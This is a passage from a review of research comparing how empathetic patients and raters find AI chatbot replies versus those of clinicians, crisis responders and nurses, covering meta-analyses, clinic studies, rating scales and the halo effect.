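Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 people in total compared supportive messages from ChatGPT with messages from people, including trained crisis responders. Participants rated ChatGPT's messages as more compassionate even when they knew that AI had written them, as Richter and colleagues report. Neither hurried volunteers nor raters who secretly guessed the source can explain this result. However, crisis responders normally work in live conversation, so a single written message may not show them at their best.

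Ovsyannikova and colleagues also looked for a reason for ChatGPT's lead in compassion, and found that ratings of responsiveness (how well a message conveyed understanding and validation) statistically accounted for at least some of it. This is plausible but explains less than it seems to, because a reader who likes a message will probably rate it highly for both compassion and responsiveness, and the two ratings may largely reflect one good impression.

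*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* (Ong and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 effect sizes from this wider literature. All of them favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the AI reply scores higher than the human one. The meta-analysis accompanies *AI-Generated Empathy*, which reviews 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column for psychology teachers.

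Nineteen out of 19 is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but not quite as strong as 19 separate confirmations, since one paper can supply several effect sizes and studies that find no difference may be harder to publish. The research community is also small. Inzlicht, for example, is an author of both the crisis responder experiments and *AI-Generated Empathy*.

The estimate of 0.54 is well below the 0.87 for health professionals, and the effort of the human writers may be part of the reason. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) recruited writers with a psychology background through the freelance site Upwork to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Their replies averaged 234 words, as long as those of GPT-4 Turbo and longer than those of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The human replies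 scored 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies scored between 4.14 and 4.20, with d from 0.37 to 0.45.

At that size, the AI reply would be rated more empathetic about 60 to 62 times in 100. The first forum study had an SMD of 1.91, which corresponds to 91 times in 100. Some of that gap comes from averaging three raters' scores before calculating the SMD, but much of it is probably because the forum replies were short ones from busy volunteers, while people in other studies were hired to write full replies.

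### A second medical review

Richter and colleagues report an even larger average for medical studies, an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). Their review came out in July 2026, but its search ended in March 2025. The average comes from only four studies, three of which Howcroft and colleagues also pooled, so it adds little independent confirmation.

The fourth study, by Yan and colleagues (2025), provides the new evidence. In 1,578 paired evaluations of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT scored about 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and the gastroenterologists 3.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Richter and colleagues suggest that these specialists may have written fairly empathetic replies, leaving ChatGPT little room to do better.

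Richter and colleagues' average of 1.02 is hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues calculated SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three shared studies. Adding the near-zero result of the fourth, the bowel disease study, gives a simple average of about 0.6, and a random-effects analysis would be unlikely to give a much higher figure. Richter and colleagues also say that the average rises to about 1.25 without the bowel disease study, but Howcroft and colleagues' figures for the other three average 0.80.

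The two teams may have estimated missing standard deviations differently. Richter and colleagues are also inconsistent about which studies they pooled. Their methods section lists the study by Ayers and colleagues, but their results section lists the one on bowel disease instead. Their abstract gives 9.8 as the odds ratio for the Ayers study, but that figure is the ratio of two percentages. The odds ratio is 17, based on 88 empathetic replies out of 195 against 9 out of 195.

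The pooled figure of 1.02 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect's size. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026), a commentary on the review, quotes it without mentioning these problems.

### Why the estimates differ

Mishuris and colleagues attribute the disagreement to study design, response format, raters and prompting at least as much as to any real difference in how well the replies communicate. The individual studies support this and suggest that the professionals' relationship with the patient is also a factor.

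Professionals answered their own patients in two studies, the internal medicine study (0.48) and the pooled dermatology study (−0.99). Both results are well below the simple average of the other 11 pooled studies, which is about 1.1. Two studies can't establish a pattern, especially as the dermatology study used the older model. But lower results make sense here, since a clinician who knows the patient can write things that a chatbot given only one message can't.

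Results also depend on who rates the replies. Xu and colleagues ran their lupus study in Chinese and English, with both rheumatologists and patients as raters. In Chinese, the rheumatologists rated GPT-4's replies significantly higher than their colleagues' replies, by 0.48 points out of 10, while the patients' ratings showed no significant difference. In English, the patients rated GPT-4's replies higher by 1.32 points, while the rheumatologists' ratings showed no clear gap. With only one language and one kind of rater, the study could have found a large advantage or none.

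Ratings also varied with the chatbot and its instructions. On the autism questions, GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians, while ERNIE Bot scored slightly lower. In the breast reconstruction study, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not.

Thirteen studies are too few to separate the factors statistically and work out how much each contributes, because the factors often occur together. A study with forum volunteers may also have clinicians as raters, a single-item scale and no limit on length. Researchers could learn more by changing one factor at a time, for instance by asking the same doctors to answer once in a hurry and once with 20 minutes available.

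### Newer models

Most of the evidence concerns models that are now several generations old. All 13 studies in the main pool used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the three models that Gueorguieva and colleagues compared with their hired writers date from 2023 and 2024. Some studies of models from 2025 have no human comparison. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, for example, patients and physicians ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 against other systems, including Google Search, but not against clinicians.

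The few comparisons of 2025 models with professionals have mixed results. In the pilot of the OMNI rubric, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily outscored physicians on Reddit. Two studies with stronger human competition did not find the usual chatbot advantage.

*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in a Croatian emergency eye clinic. Each of 129 patients read two discharge texts, one written by a clinician and one by GPT-5 from the same clinical facts, without knowing who had written them. The researchers put both into the same layout and aimed for 130 to 150 words. Patients rated the clinicians' texts 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's texts 3.97. The gap is about −0.46 standard deviations, which is below the whole prediction interval for GPT-4.

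The task helps to explain this, because a discharge text sets out a diagnosis, a treatment and warning signs rather than answering a worried message. The prompt asked GPT-5 to be warm but also required fixed headings and bullet points and ruled out a closing remark, which left little room for warmth. Even so, patients were split almost evenly in their overall preference, with 47 choosing the clinician's text, 43 choosing GPT-5's and 39 having no preference.

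For *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios about dying patients in intensive care, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Experienced intensive care doctors were asked to answer clearly and empathetically, and GPT-5 was given a similar prompt. Thirty health professionals and 15 other people rated the replies blind. In the main analysis, empathy scores for the doctors and GPT-5 did not differ significantly in either group of raters. Among the health professionals, both had a median of 3.2 out of 5.

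A third set of replies, GPT-5 drafts that other doctors had revised, did much better, with a median empathy rating of 4.3 from the health professionals. Having doctors revise drafts is close to what Ayers and colleagues originally proposed for chatbots, though the test used invented scenarios and lacked the time pressure of a real ward. Kokita and colleagues caution that they can't separate the value of GPT-5's draft from the value of writing in two stages, since nobody revised the replies that doctors wrote alone.

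The two studies show that a newer model doesn't necessarily get higher empathy ratings than professionals who are writing for their own patients or have been told to show empathy. Neither study tested an older model on the same material, so they don't show that GPT-5 writes less empathetically than its predecessors.

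## Studies in clinics and live conversations

Most professionals in the pooled studies were answering strangers. In a clinic, staff often know the patient, can open the health record and have to act on what they read. Of the two pooled studies in which staff wrote to their own patients, one favoured GPT-4 and the other favoured dermatologists.

### Clinicians answering their own patients

Both studies used messages from a patient portal, a secure website where patients write to their clinic. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) took its messages from internal medicine clinics at New York University. The clinics were testing a tool from the health records company Epic, in which GPT-4 drafts a reply to each message. GPT-4 also received details from the patient's record, such as recent test results or a list of medicines.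 Staff could not yet see the drafts, so they wrote their own replies.

The researchers emailed 1,189 addresses to recruit primary care physicians as raters, and 16 volunteered. These physicians rated the replies blind and scored GPT-4 and the staff about equally for information (3.53 and 3.41 out of 5), but GPT-4 higher for communication style (3.70 against 3.38).

When raters judged a reply more useful than a blank page, they ticked their reasons from a list that included empathy, but they did not rate empathy on a scale. They ticked it for 32 of 86 usable GPT-4 drafts (37.2%) and 13 of 79 usable staff replies (16.5%). The SMD of 0.48 that Howcroft and colleagues give for this study appears to be the difference between these proportions, 0.207, divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score, about 0.43. It compares how often raters chose empathy as a reason to use a reply, not how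 empathetic they found the replies.

Small and colleagues were surprised that staff did not use their knowledge of patients to write more empathetically than GPT-4. The choice of messages may partly explain this. The researchers discarded 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed because raters would have needed outside information, such as a laboratory value, to judge the replies. Knowing the patient would probably have helped staff most with those messages. The raters' agreement on communication style was also only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce, so another 16 physicians might have given quite different results.

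In *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions*, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 31 portal messages that dermatologists had answered, and deleted its statements that it could not give medical advice. Seven physicians and three other people rated both sets of replies blind. They strongly preferred the dermatologists' replies and rated them higher for empathy and readability. Howcroft and colleagues report that the empathy difference was significant among the physicians (p = 0.001) but not among the other three raters (p = 0.09), who also tended to favour the dermatologists.

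Thirty-one messages from one specialty can't show whether the dermatologists did better because they knew their patients or because GPT-3.5 was a weaker model.

Other portal studies have found little or no difference in empathy. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, health professionals judged GPT's replies comparable to real ones. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to people with cancer. On patient-education questions, physicians and the chatbot both had a median empathy score of 4 out of 5, though physicians received the top score more often. The panel trusted the two about equally on these questions. On questions about medical decisions, the panel placed the chatbot's replies in the two lowest categories for trustworthiness in 49% of ratings, compared with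 7% for the physicians' replies.

*Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* tested a model that the researchers had trained further using only data from their own health system. Its replies scored about the same as the physicians' originals on empathy, accuracy and usefulness. ChatGPT, without this local training, scored higher than the locally trained models. A model trained on busy clinicians' messages apparently writes much as they do, so chatbots' usual advantage in empathy probably depends on the style their developers trained into them.

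### Live dermatology chats

The second dermatology study in the review, by Li and colleagues (2024), used transcripts of real-time text chats. According to Howcroft and colleagues, it compared dermatologists with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for medical questions. A human expert could block unsafe replies, and when patients sent photographs, a person described them to the model.

The researchers counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion instead of asking for ratings. The dermatologists made significantly more of these statements overall, although the model made more statements of compassion. A count is a crude measure, since three routine acknowledgements count for more than one that shows real understanding. The review also found no mention of blinding, so the coders may have known who wrote each statement.

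Li and colleagues point out that nobody had prompted the model to use empathetic language. This may partly explain the result, but nobody prompted for empathy in the other studies in the review either, and ChatGPT usually scored well in them. Med-PaLM 2 was designed to answer medical questions and may have had less training in friendly conversation.

### A randomised trial at a hospital reception desk

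The only randomised trial in the review took place at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, assigned patients with a question at reception to either a nurse or a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. They analysed 2,164 queries, 1,080 from the chatbot group and 1,084 from the nurse group. Patients asked, for example, where to have a blood test or which department to visit for a cough.

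Patients in the chatbot group spoke into a microphone, software turned their speech into text, and the chatbot's reply was played aloud. If an alert system detected uncertainty in a reply, a nurse reviewed and corrected it. Patients in the other group spoke to a nurse face to face. All the patients knew whether they were dealing with a nurse or a chatbot, but the panel of experts and lay people who later rated the written records did not.

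The panel gave the chatbot group an average of 4.14 out of 5 for empathy and the nurse group 3.27 (a standardized mean difference of 0.79). Satisfaction, the trial's main outcome, averaged 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 with the nurses. Patients and staff returned to the same question in 3.2% of chatbot conversations and 14.4% of nurse conversations. Negative emotion appeared in 2.4% of chatbot conversations and 7.8% of nurse conversations.

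These last figures describe what happened in real conversations, which makes them more informative than a stranger's opinion of a single reply. But they are less precise than the number of patients suggests, because only 20 nurses took part and a few brusque ones could have affected hundreds of conversations. The nurses rotated between the two groups every four hours. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, notes that the analysis does not appear to allow for differences between nurses or shifts.

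The empathy ratings also leave out most of what a nurse does. In an example from the tests before the trial, a patient asked where the gastroenterology department was. The nurse replied "Area B on the first floor" and scored 2 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location, wished the patient a nice day, invited further questions and scored 4. The evaluators had only the words, so they could not see whether the nurse smiled or pointed down the corridor, or hear how the chatbot's good wishes sounded in a synthetic voice.

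Some of the nurses' help was practical. When a parent said a wheezing child had suddenly started struggling to breathe, the nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and promised to tell the staff there to expect them. The chatbot said it was very sorry, but directed the family to the paediatric department on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only afterwards. The evaluators scored the nurse 5 for safety and the chatbot 1. Telling the emergency staff is a clear example of motivational empathy, and a chatbot that can only talk to the patient cannot do this.

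In Wan and colleagues' tests, the empathy score also depended little on whether a reply was correct. When they removed the hospital-specific information from the chatbot, it had to guess where departments were and how procedures worked. Its score for factual accuracy fell from 4.18 to 1.98, but evaluators' score for its empathy stayed at 4.12.

GPT-3.5 without any of the team's changes scored 3.33 for empathy in these tests, about the same as the nurses' 3.39. A version with neither the hospital information nor the extra training still scored 4.10, so the advantage probably came from the prompt, in which several sample answers ended with good wishes or an offer of more help. Nurses could easily improve their own empathy scores by copying a few such phrases.

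### Consultations with actors and with patients

In the studies described so far, the people who rated empathy had not taken part in the conversation. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot designed for medical consultations, was tested differently. In a study published in *Nature*, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians across 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and consulted by text chat. The study had a randomised crossover design, with the same scenarios used for both AMIE and the physicians, in random order.

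The chatbot AMIE performed strongly on both diagnosis and conversation, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised). This is better evidence than ratings of single replies, because AMIE had to ask useful questions and respond to the answers. But the patients were actors, who weren't ill or frightened and couldn't report whether the conversation relieved a real worry. Text chat also suits a chatbot better than physicians, who normally rely on voice and expression as well as words.

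*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE, now running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient became very distressed or was at risk of harm.

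The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat. The questionnaires also covered how well AMIE managed patients' concerns and built a relationship with them.

The study can't show whether patients found AMIE more empathetic than a doctor, because no doctors held the same conversations. The satisfaction ratings may also partly reflect human contact. After each chat, the supervising physician spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the questionnaire.

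The patients were also a selected group. They had volunteered, already had an appointment with a clinician and could use a computer. Empathy matters a great deal in consultations about mental health, but Brodeur and colleagues excluded people whose main complaint was psychiatric because nobody had validated AMIE for such problems.

### Drafts that clinicians revise

Hospitals have mostly used chatbots to draft messages for clinicians to edit. The strongest sign that this can improve empathy ratings is the intensive care study by Kokita and colleagues, in which GPT-5 drafts revised by doctors scored higher than texts by either alone. The health professionals' ratings imply that about 85% of the revised texts would score 4 or 5 for empathy, compared with 43% of the doctors' texts and 42% of GPT-5's. The 15 raters from outside health care also scored the revised texts highest, with a median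 of 4.1, compared with 3.0 for the doctors' texts and 3.3 for GPT-5's.

Length does not explain this result. GPT-5's texts were the shortest, with a median of 234 Japanese characters, compared with 336 for the doctors' texts and 499 for the revised texts, and adjusting for length barely changed the differences. The small gap between GPT-5 and the doctors is less certain. In the main analysis, their empathy ratings did not differ significantly. In a second analysis, which used every individual rating, GPT-5 led by 0.22 points among raters from outside health care and by 0.12 points among health professionals, though the lead among health professionals was not quite significant.

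It is still unclear why revision helped so much. Kokita and colleagues did not analyse what the doctors changed, and different doctors wrote the unaided texts, so those who revised may have been better writers. The study also did not record how long the revisions took, which matters on a busy ward.

Evidence from working clinics is less encouraging about whether AI drafts save time. One of the larger studies, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, examined 10,679 replies to patients in primary care. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer messages. Some found the drafts helpful for adding empathy, while others thought the tone was too nice. In the examples, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest, so the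 messages patients received may have combined warm wording from the model with the physician's medical judgement.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern across 35 studies of AI drafts, although most used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. That may be a real benefit, since editing a draft can feel easier than starting from nothing even when it takes as long. The studies usually measured message length and the amount of editing, which don't show whether patients were better off.

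### Are overloaded clinicians a fair comparison?

Jeremy Howick, who co-wrote the review by Howcroft and colleagues, thinks the chatbots' advantage mostly reflects the conditions in which clinicians work. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, writes that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, and must follow set protocols. At least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout, which makes empathy harder to sustain. He thinks the health system has made doctors work like machines, so he is not surprised that a machine does better. On this account, the ratings reflect how little empathy exhausted doctors can put into a message, and are a poor guide to how much empathy people can show.

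(The article also states that the raters used validated tools, which nearly all of them did not.)

Several of the clinical results fit this explanation. The intensive care doctors, who had more than ten years' experience and instructions to write empathetically, roughly matched GPT-5. In Small and colleagues' study, 40 staff replies and 27 GPT-4 drafts scored badly for communication. Raters objected to the tone of 18 of the staff replies but only 3 of the drafts. Small and colleagues suggest that time pressure may be the cause.

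Pressure on staff also seems to affect how often negative emotion appears in conversations at reception desks. Before their trial, Wan and colleagues recorded more than 35,000 conversations between patients and nurses at ten desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. Negative emotion appeared in 1.0% of conversations at one paediatric desk and 14.1% at an emergency desk. These desks also had different kinds of patients, so the comparison is only suggestive.

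Overload can't be the whole explanation. The freelance writers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study had time to write more than 200 words per reply but still scored lower than the models. The dermatologists in Reynolds and colleagues' study answered messages as part of their ordinary work and scored higher than GPT-3.5. The nurses in Wan and colleagues' early tests matched plain GPT-3.5 and fell behind only after the researchers added a friendlier prompt. These results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the model and its instructions as well as on how tired the clinicians are.

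Howick's argument is most convincing as an objection to the claim that chatbots are better at empathy than people can be. It is less convincing for a patient choosing between a chatbot and the care available, because the human reply that patient would get is the hurried one. Howick accepts that hurried care is a problem, and wants health systems to cut paperwork and give doctors more time with patients. He suggests AI could take over some of the administrative work.

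### Voice, touch and what happens afterwards

All the empathy comparisons in the review relied on written text, including the one in which the chatbot spoke aloud. Much medical care is spoken, however. Telephone calls alone make up 26% of general practice appointments, according to Howcroft and colleagues, who found no studies comparing the newer voice-enabled chatbots with professionals. A voice could make a chatbot's replies warmer, but it could also make them seem less empathetic if the tone did not suit what the patient had just said.

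Text also leaves out nonverbal care, so a rater who sees only a transcript cannot score it. Howick gives the examples of holding a frightened child's hand during a painful procedure and sitting in silence with a dying patient.

These studies also do not follow a relationship over time. A patient who sees the same doctor for years learns whether that doctor remembers earlier worries, returns calls and admits mistakes. Richter and colleagues found no study that directly assessed long-term trust, and found mixed results for patient satisfaction. In the AMIE study, each patient talked with the chatbot once.

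The most important gap is evidence on health outcomes. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathetic care from human professionals reduces pain and anxiety, but an empathetic text from a chatbot may not have the same effect. The benefit may come partly from knowing that a particular person is paying attention and will help if things get worse. Howcroft and colleagues call the clinical relevance of the higher ratings uncertain, and Howick adds that none of the 15 studies measured harms, such as missed warning signs or bad advice.

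One study in Richter and colleagues' review comes closer to measuring a practical benefit. When GPT-4 simplified pathology reports, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. This gain came from clearer explanations, which a text can provide without trying to sound caring.

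## What an empathy rating measures

Most of these comparisons rely on a single question that the researchers wrote themselves. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured empathy with one question, and 14 used an unvalidated measure. Validating a scale means checking that different raters give the same reply similar scores, that a rater's scores are stable over time, and that high scores accompany other signs of the quality being measured. Only three of the 15 studies reported any test of reliability, which covers the first two of these checks.

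Unreliable scales don't explain the chatbots' lead. Random rating errors tend to shrink the standardized mean difference (SMD), because they spread the scores out and the SMD divides the gap between the averages by that spread. A more serious possibility is that raters consistently reward something other than empathy. In the first forum study, they gave 4.67 out of 5 to head injury advice that contained no sympathy.

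### One question, several meanings

Raters in different studies also answered different questions. Some judged bedside manner, friendliness or compassion. In the autism study, He and colleagues asked raters for one score covering "respect, communication, compassion, and emotional connection", on a scale from "lacking" to "very humane". A courteous, clear reply with no emotional connection could reasonably get a 2 from one rater and a 4 from another.

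Yonatan-Leus and Brukner, who compared GPT-4 with licensed therapists, asked only about empathic concern, the motivational component of empathy. Wan and colleagues, who studied a reception desk in Shenzhen, asked whether a reply considered the patient's perspective, which is closer to cognitive empathy. Xu and colleagues asked how well an answer about lupus conveyed both understanding and care. The pooled SMD of 0.87 averages results from ratings on all of these questions.

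A single question is quick to answer, and most people have a working idea of what empathy means. But if a reply scores 4, the researchers can't tell whether the rater was thinking of its kindness, its clarity or its good manners. With several questions, they could compare the answers, and a mistake on one would matter less.

### A scale made for consultations

The one validated measure in the review was the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, which Stewart Mercer and colleagues published in 2004. After seeing a doctor, the patient rates the doctor from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on ten things:

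1. making the patient feel at ease
2. letting the patient tell their story
3. really listening
4. being interested in the patient as a whole person
5. fully understanding the patient's concerns
6. showing care and compassion
7. being positive
8. explaining things clearly
9. helping the patient to take control
10. making a plan of action with the patient

The total score runs from 10 to 50. *An Outpatient Cross-Sectional Study of Physicians' Empathy From the Patients' Perspective* (AlFaris, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used an Arabic version as Mercer and colleagues intended, by having outpatients rate physicians in four disciplines.

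Several of the ten items in the CARE measure presuppose a consultation. Someone who reads one written answer can judge whether it explains things clearly, sounds positive and perhaps shows compassion. But they can't judge how well the writer listened to their story, because they haven't told one, and making a plan together takes at least two turns. For those items, the reader has to imagine how the writer would behave in person or rely on a general impression of the text. Evidence that CARE works after an appointment therefore doesn't establish that it works for a single written answer.

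Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, used it to rate written answers on a screen, with one change to its wording. Five Italian neurologists listed 14 questions that people with multiple sclerosis often emailed them, and 19 others picked the four most common and relevant. Another five wrote the answers by consensus in online meetings. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered the same four questions, and a separate group of five neurologists found no errors in its answers. Then 1,133 patients, about 40% of those invited, rated both sets without knowing who had written them.

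| Question | CARE score, ChatGPT / neurologists | Satisfaction (1 to 5), ChatGPT / neurologists | Patients preferring ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tired in summer | 34.24 / 28.91 | 3.63 / 3.02 | 68.8% |
| New lesion on a brain scan | 31.25 / 30.89 | 3.62 / 3.30 | 59.3% |
| Tired when walking: is it a relapse? | 32.38 / 31.58 | 3.22 / 3.63 | 38.6% |
| Is an antibiotic safe to take? | 29.54 / 30.87 | 3.17 / 3.57 | 38.0% |

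After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Maida and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 2.11. This result appears in the pooled analysis as an SMD of 0.15, the smallest in a chatbot's favour.

Almost the whole lead comes from the question about summer tiredness, where ChatGPT was 5.33 points ahead. On the other three questions, ChatGPT and the neurologists scored about the same on average. The lead on other emails has to be estimated from just four gaps (5.33, 0.36, 0.80 and −1.33). Their average is 1.29, with a standard error of about 1.42. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the interval runs from about −3.2 to 5.8. The neurologists could easily score higher on a different set of emails.

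This study doesn't establish that the chatbots' advantage nearly disappears once researchers use a proper scale, because it also differed from most of the others in several other ways. Patients did the rating, the model was the older GPT-3.5, and five specialists had worked on answers that a doctor on a forum might have written in a minute. The scale could also have reduced the SMD artificially, since patients who have to guess at half the items add noise to the total.

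The satisfaction ratings suggest that the replies mattered more than the scale. Patients rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the overall difference was 0.03 points, so they also rated the two sets of answers about equally when asked a simple question. To find out what the scale contributes, researchers would have to give the same replies to the same kind of raters, with half the raters using CARE and half answering a single question.

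### The halo effect

A rater who likes a reply may score it highly on everything. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who thought a man intelligent also tended to rate his physique and character highly.

The ratings in this literature often rise and fall together, as we would expect from a halo effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, 2024), 188 people, most of them health care workers, rated replies to complaints sent to a hospital. GPT-4's median score was 8 out of 10 for each of appropriateness, quality, empathy and satisfaction, while the hospital's own replies scored 4 for empathy and 5 for the other three. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, participants rated trust, liking and goodness alongside empathy and quality. In the 2023 forum study, quality and empathy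 were correlated.

Even experts have trouble separating such ratings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to rate supportive conversations using four sets of questions, one of which covers empathy, relevance and fluency (whether the language was easy to understand). For each of these three ratings, the other two predicted more than 90% of the variation in the experts' scores (a variance inflation factor above 10).

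Other things besides a halo effect could produce this pattern. The chatbot's replies may be better in several respects, since a writer who explains things carefully often takes care with tone too. A single feature, such as length, could raise each score independently. The concepts also overlap. Explaining things clearly is one of the ten items on the CARE scale, so a clear reply should score higher for empathy by that definition.

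Researchers can separate some of these explanations by comparing raters. Suppose Anna and Ben score the same replies for empathy and quality. Each of Anna's scores is made up of what the reply merits, how much she happens to like it, and random error:

Anna's empathy score = e + h + error

Anna's quality score = q + h + error

Here e and q are the reply's merits on empathy and quality, and h is Anna's personal liking for it. If her liking is unrelated to the merits, the covariance of her two scores, a measure of how far they move together, is cov(e, q) + var(h). Ben's liking is independent of Anna's, so the covariance of her empathy scores with his quality scores is only cov(e, q). Subtracting this from the first covariance leaves var(h), the size of the halo.

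This calculation misses any halo that the raters share. If Anna and Ben both like the same polished style, their likings are not independent, and the calculation counts the shared part as merit. A better test is to change only one thing about a reply and see which scores change.

Wan and colleagues came close to doing this when they removed the hospital's own information from their chatbot. Its accuracy score fell by more than half while its empathy score barely changed, so the evaluators were clearly not basing both scores on one overall judgment. Nobody tested the reverse, whether removing the warmth from a correct reply would change its accuracy score.

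In other results, too, empathy ratings did not match preferences. On the question about a possible relapse, patients in Maida and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT a slightly higher CARE score, yet 61% preferred the neurologists' answer. In the Croatian eye clinic, Samardzic and colleagues found higher empathy ratings for the clinicians' texts, but patients' overall preferences were split almost evenly. A halo effect probably explains some of the agreement between scores, but how much is unknown and may well vary with the kind of rater.

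### Patients and clinicians as raters

Doctors and patients might look for different things when they rate a reply's empathy. Doctors know which worries are reasonable and what a colleague could have written in the time available, while patients know what it's like to wait for a result. In a few studies, both groups rated the same replies.

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the German study by Richter and colleagues, patients and medical specialists both rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic than those of an expert panel. Patients gave ChatGPT an average empathy score of 4.18 out of 5 and the panel 2.70, and they also found ChatGPT's answers more useful. Women rated ChatGPT's empathy slightly higher than men did (4.46 against 4.14), but both rated its usefulness about the same.

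Guo and colleagues (2024) asked patients and surgeons to rate the compassion of answers about thyroid conditions. Both groups rated GPT-4's answers above those of junior and senior surgeons. The statistical evidence was stronger among the patients (p < 0.001) than among the surgeons (p = 0.007), but this doesn't establish that the patients saw a bigger difference, because a p-value also depends on the number of ratings.

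In the lupus study by Xu and colleagues, rheumatologists gave GPT-4 a bigger lead than patients did in Chinese, but patients gave it a bigger lead in English. A general rule that patients are easier to impress would fit only the English results.

The clearest comparison comes from *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), in which 45 current and former cancer patients rated replies that oncology physicians had already scored for the team's earlier study.

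| Replies by | Rated by people with cancer | Rated by oncology physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians on Reddit | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Claude, first version | 3.35 | 3.51 |
| Claude 2 | 3.72 | not rated |
| Claude 2 with added instructions | 4.11 | not rated |

The people with cancer gave slightly lower scores all round, but their scores showed nearly the same gap between Claude's first version and the physicians, 1.34 points against 1.27. This is good evidence that the chatbots' lead doesn't depend on having doctors as raters. However, the 45 participants were not typical patients. Almost three quarters were 65 or older, about three quarters were men, and more than three quarters had a degree.

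The last row of the table is more relevant to what a rating measures. The researchers told Claude 2 to find the words that expressed the patient's emotion, gave it definitions of emotional and cognitive empathy, and asked for a reply high in both. The raters received almost identical definitions. Claude's average rating rose by 0.39 points, though its replies also grew longer, which may explain part of the rise. The instructions changed how the replies read, but they are very unlikely to have given Claude the ability to share someone else's emotional experience, which was one of the definitions.

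In a 2026 study, 72.4% of people with cancer in palliative care preferred an AI's empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians, according to *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a news item from the US Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC). Both responded to the same prompt with statements of the same length, which removes two common objections to these comparisons. The researchers suggest that the AI's more positive language may explain the preference.

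This appears to be the trial of 202 patients listed in Veeva's *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship*. Another copy of the registry entry, from Syfrah (2025), describes two brief statements, one by AI and one by a palliative care physician. If only one physician wrote for the trial, the 72.4% may depend a good deal on that person's style. The trial was also designed to tell half the patients who wrote each statement, so the figure may include unblinded judgements.

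The patients in that trial chose between texts, but a high rating for a reply is a poor guide to whom people would turn to for empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe experiments in which people rated AI's empathetic replies as better than human ones and said they felt more heard. When the same people could choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, they still tended to choose a human.

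### Which parts of empathy can raters agree on?

Trained people would agree about the empathy in a text if it were easy to see. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 200 real conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and three LLMs answered the same 21 questions, divided into four sets, about the conversations.

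The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

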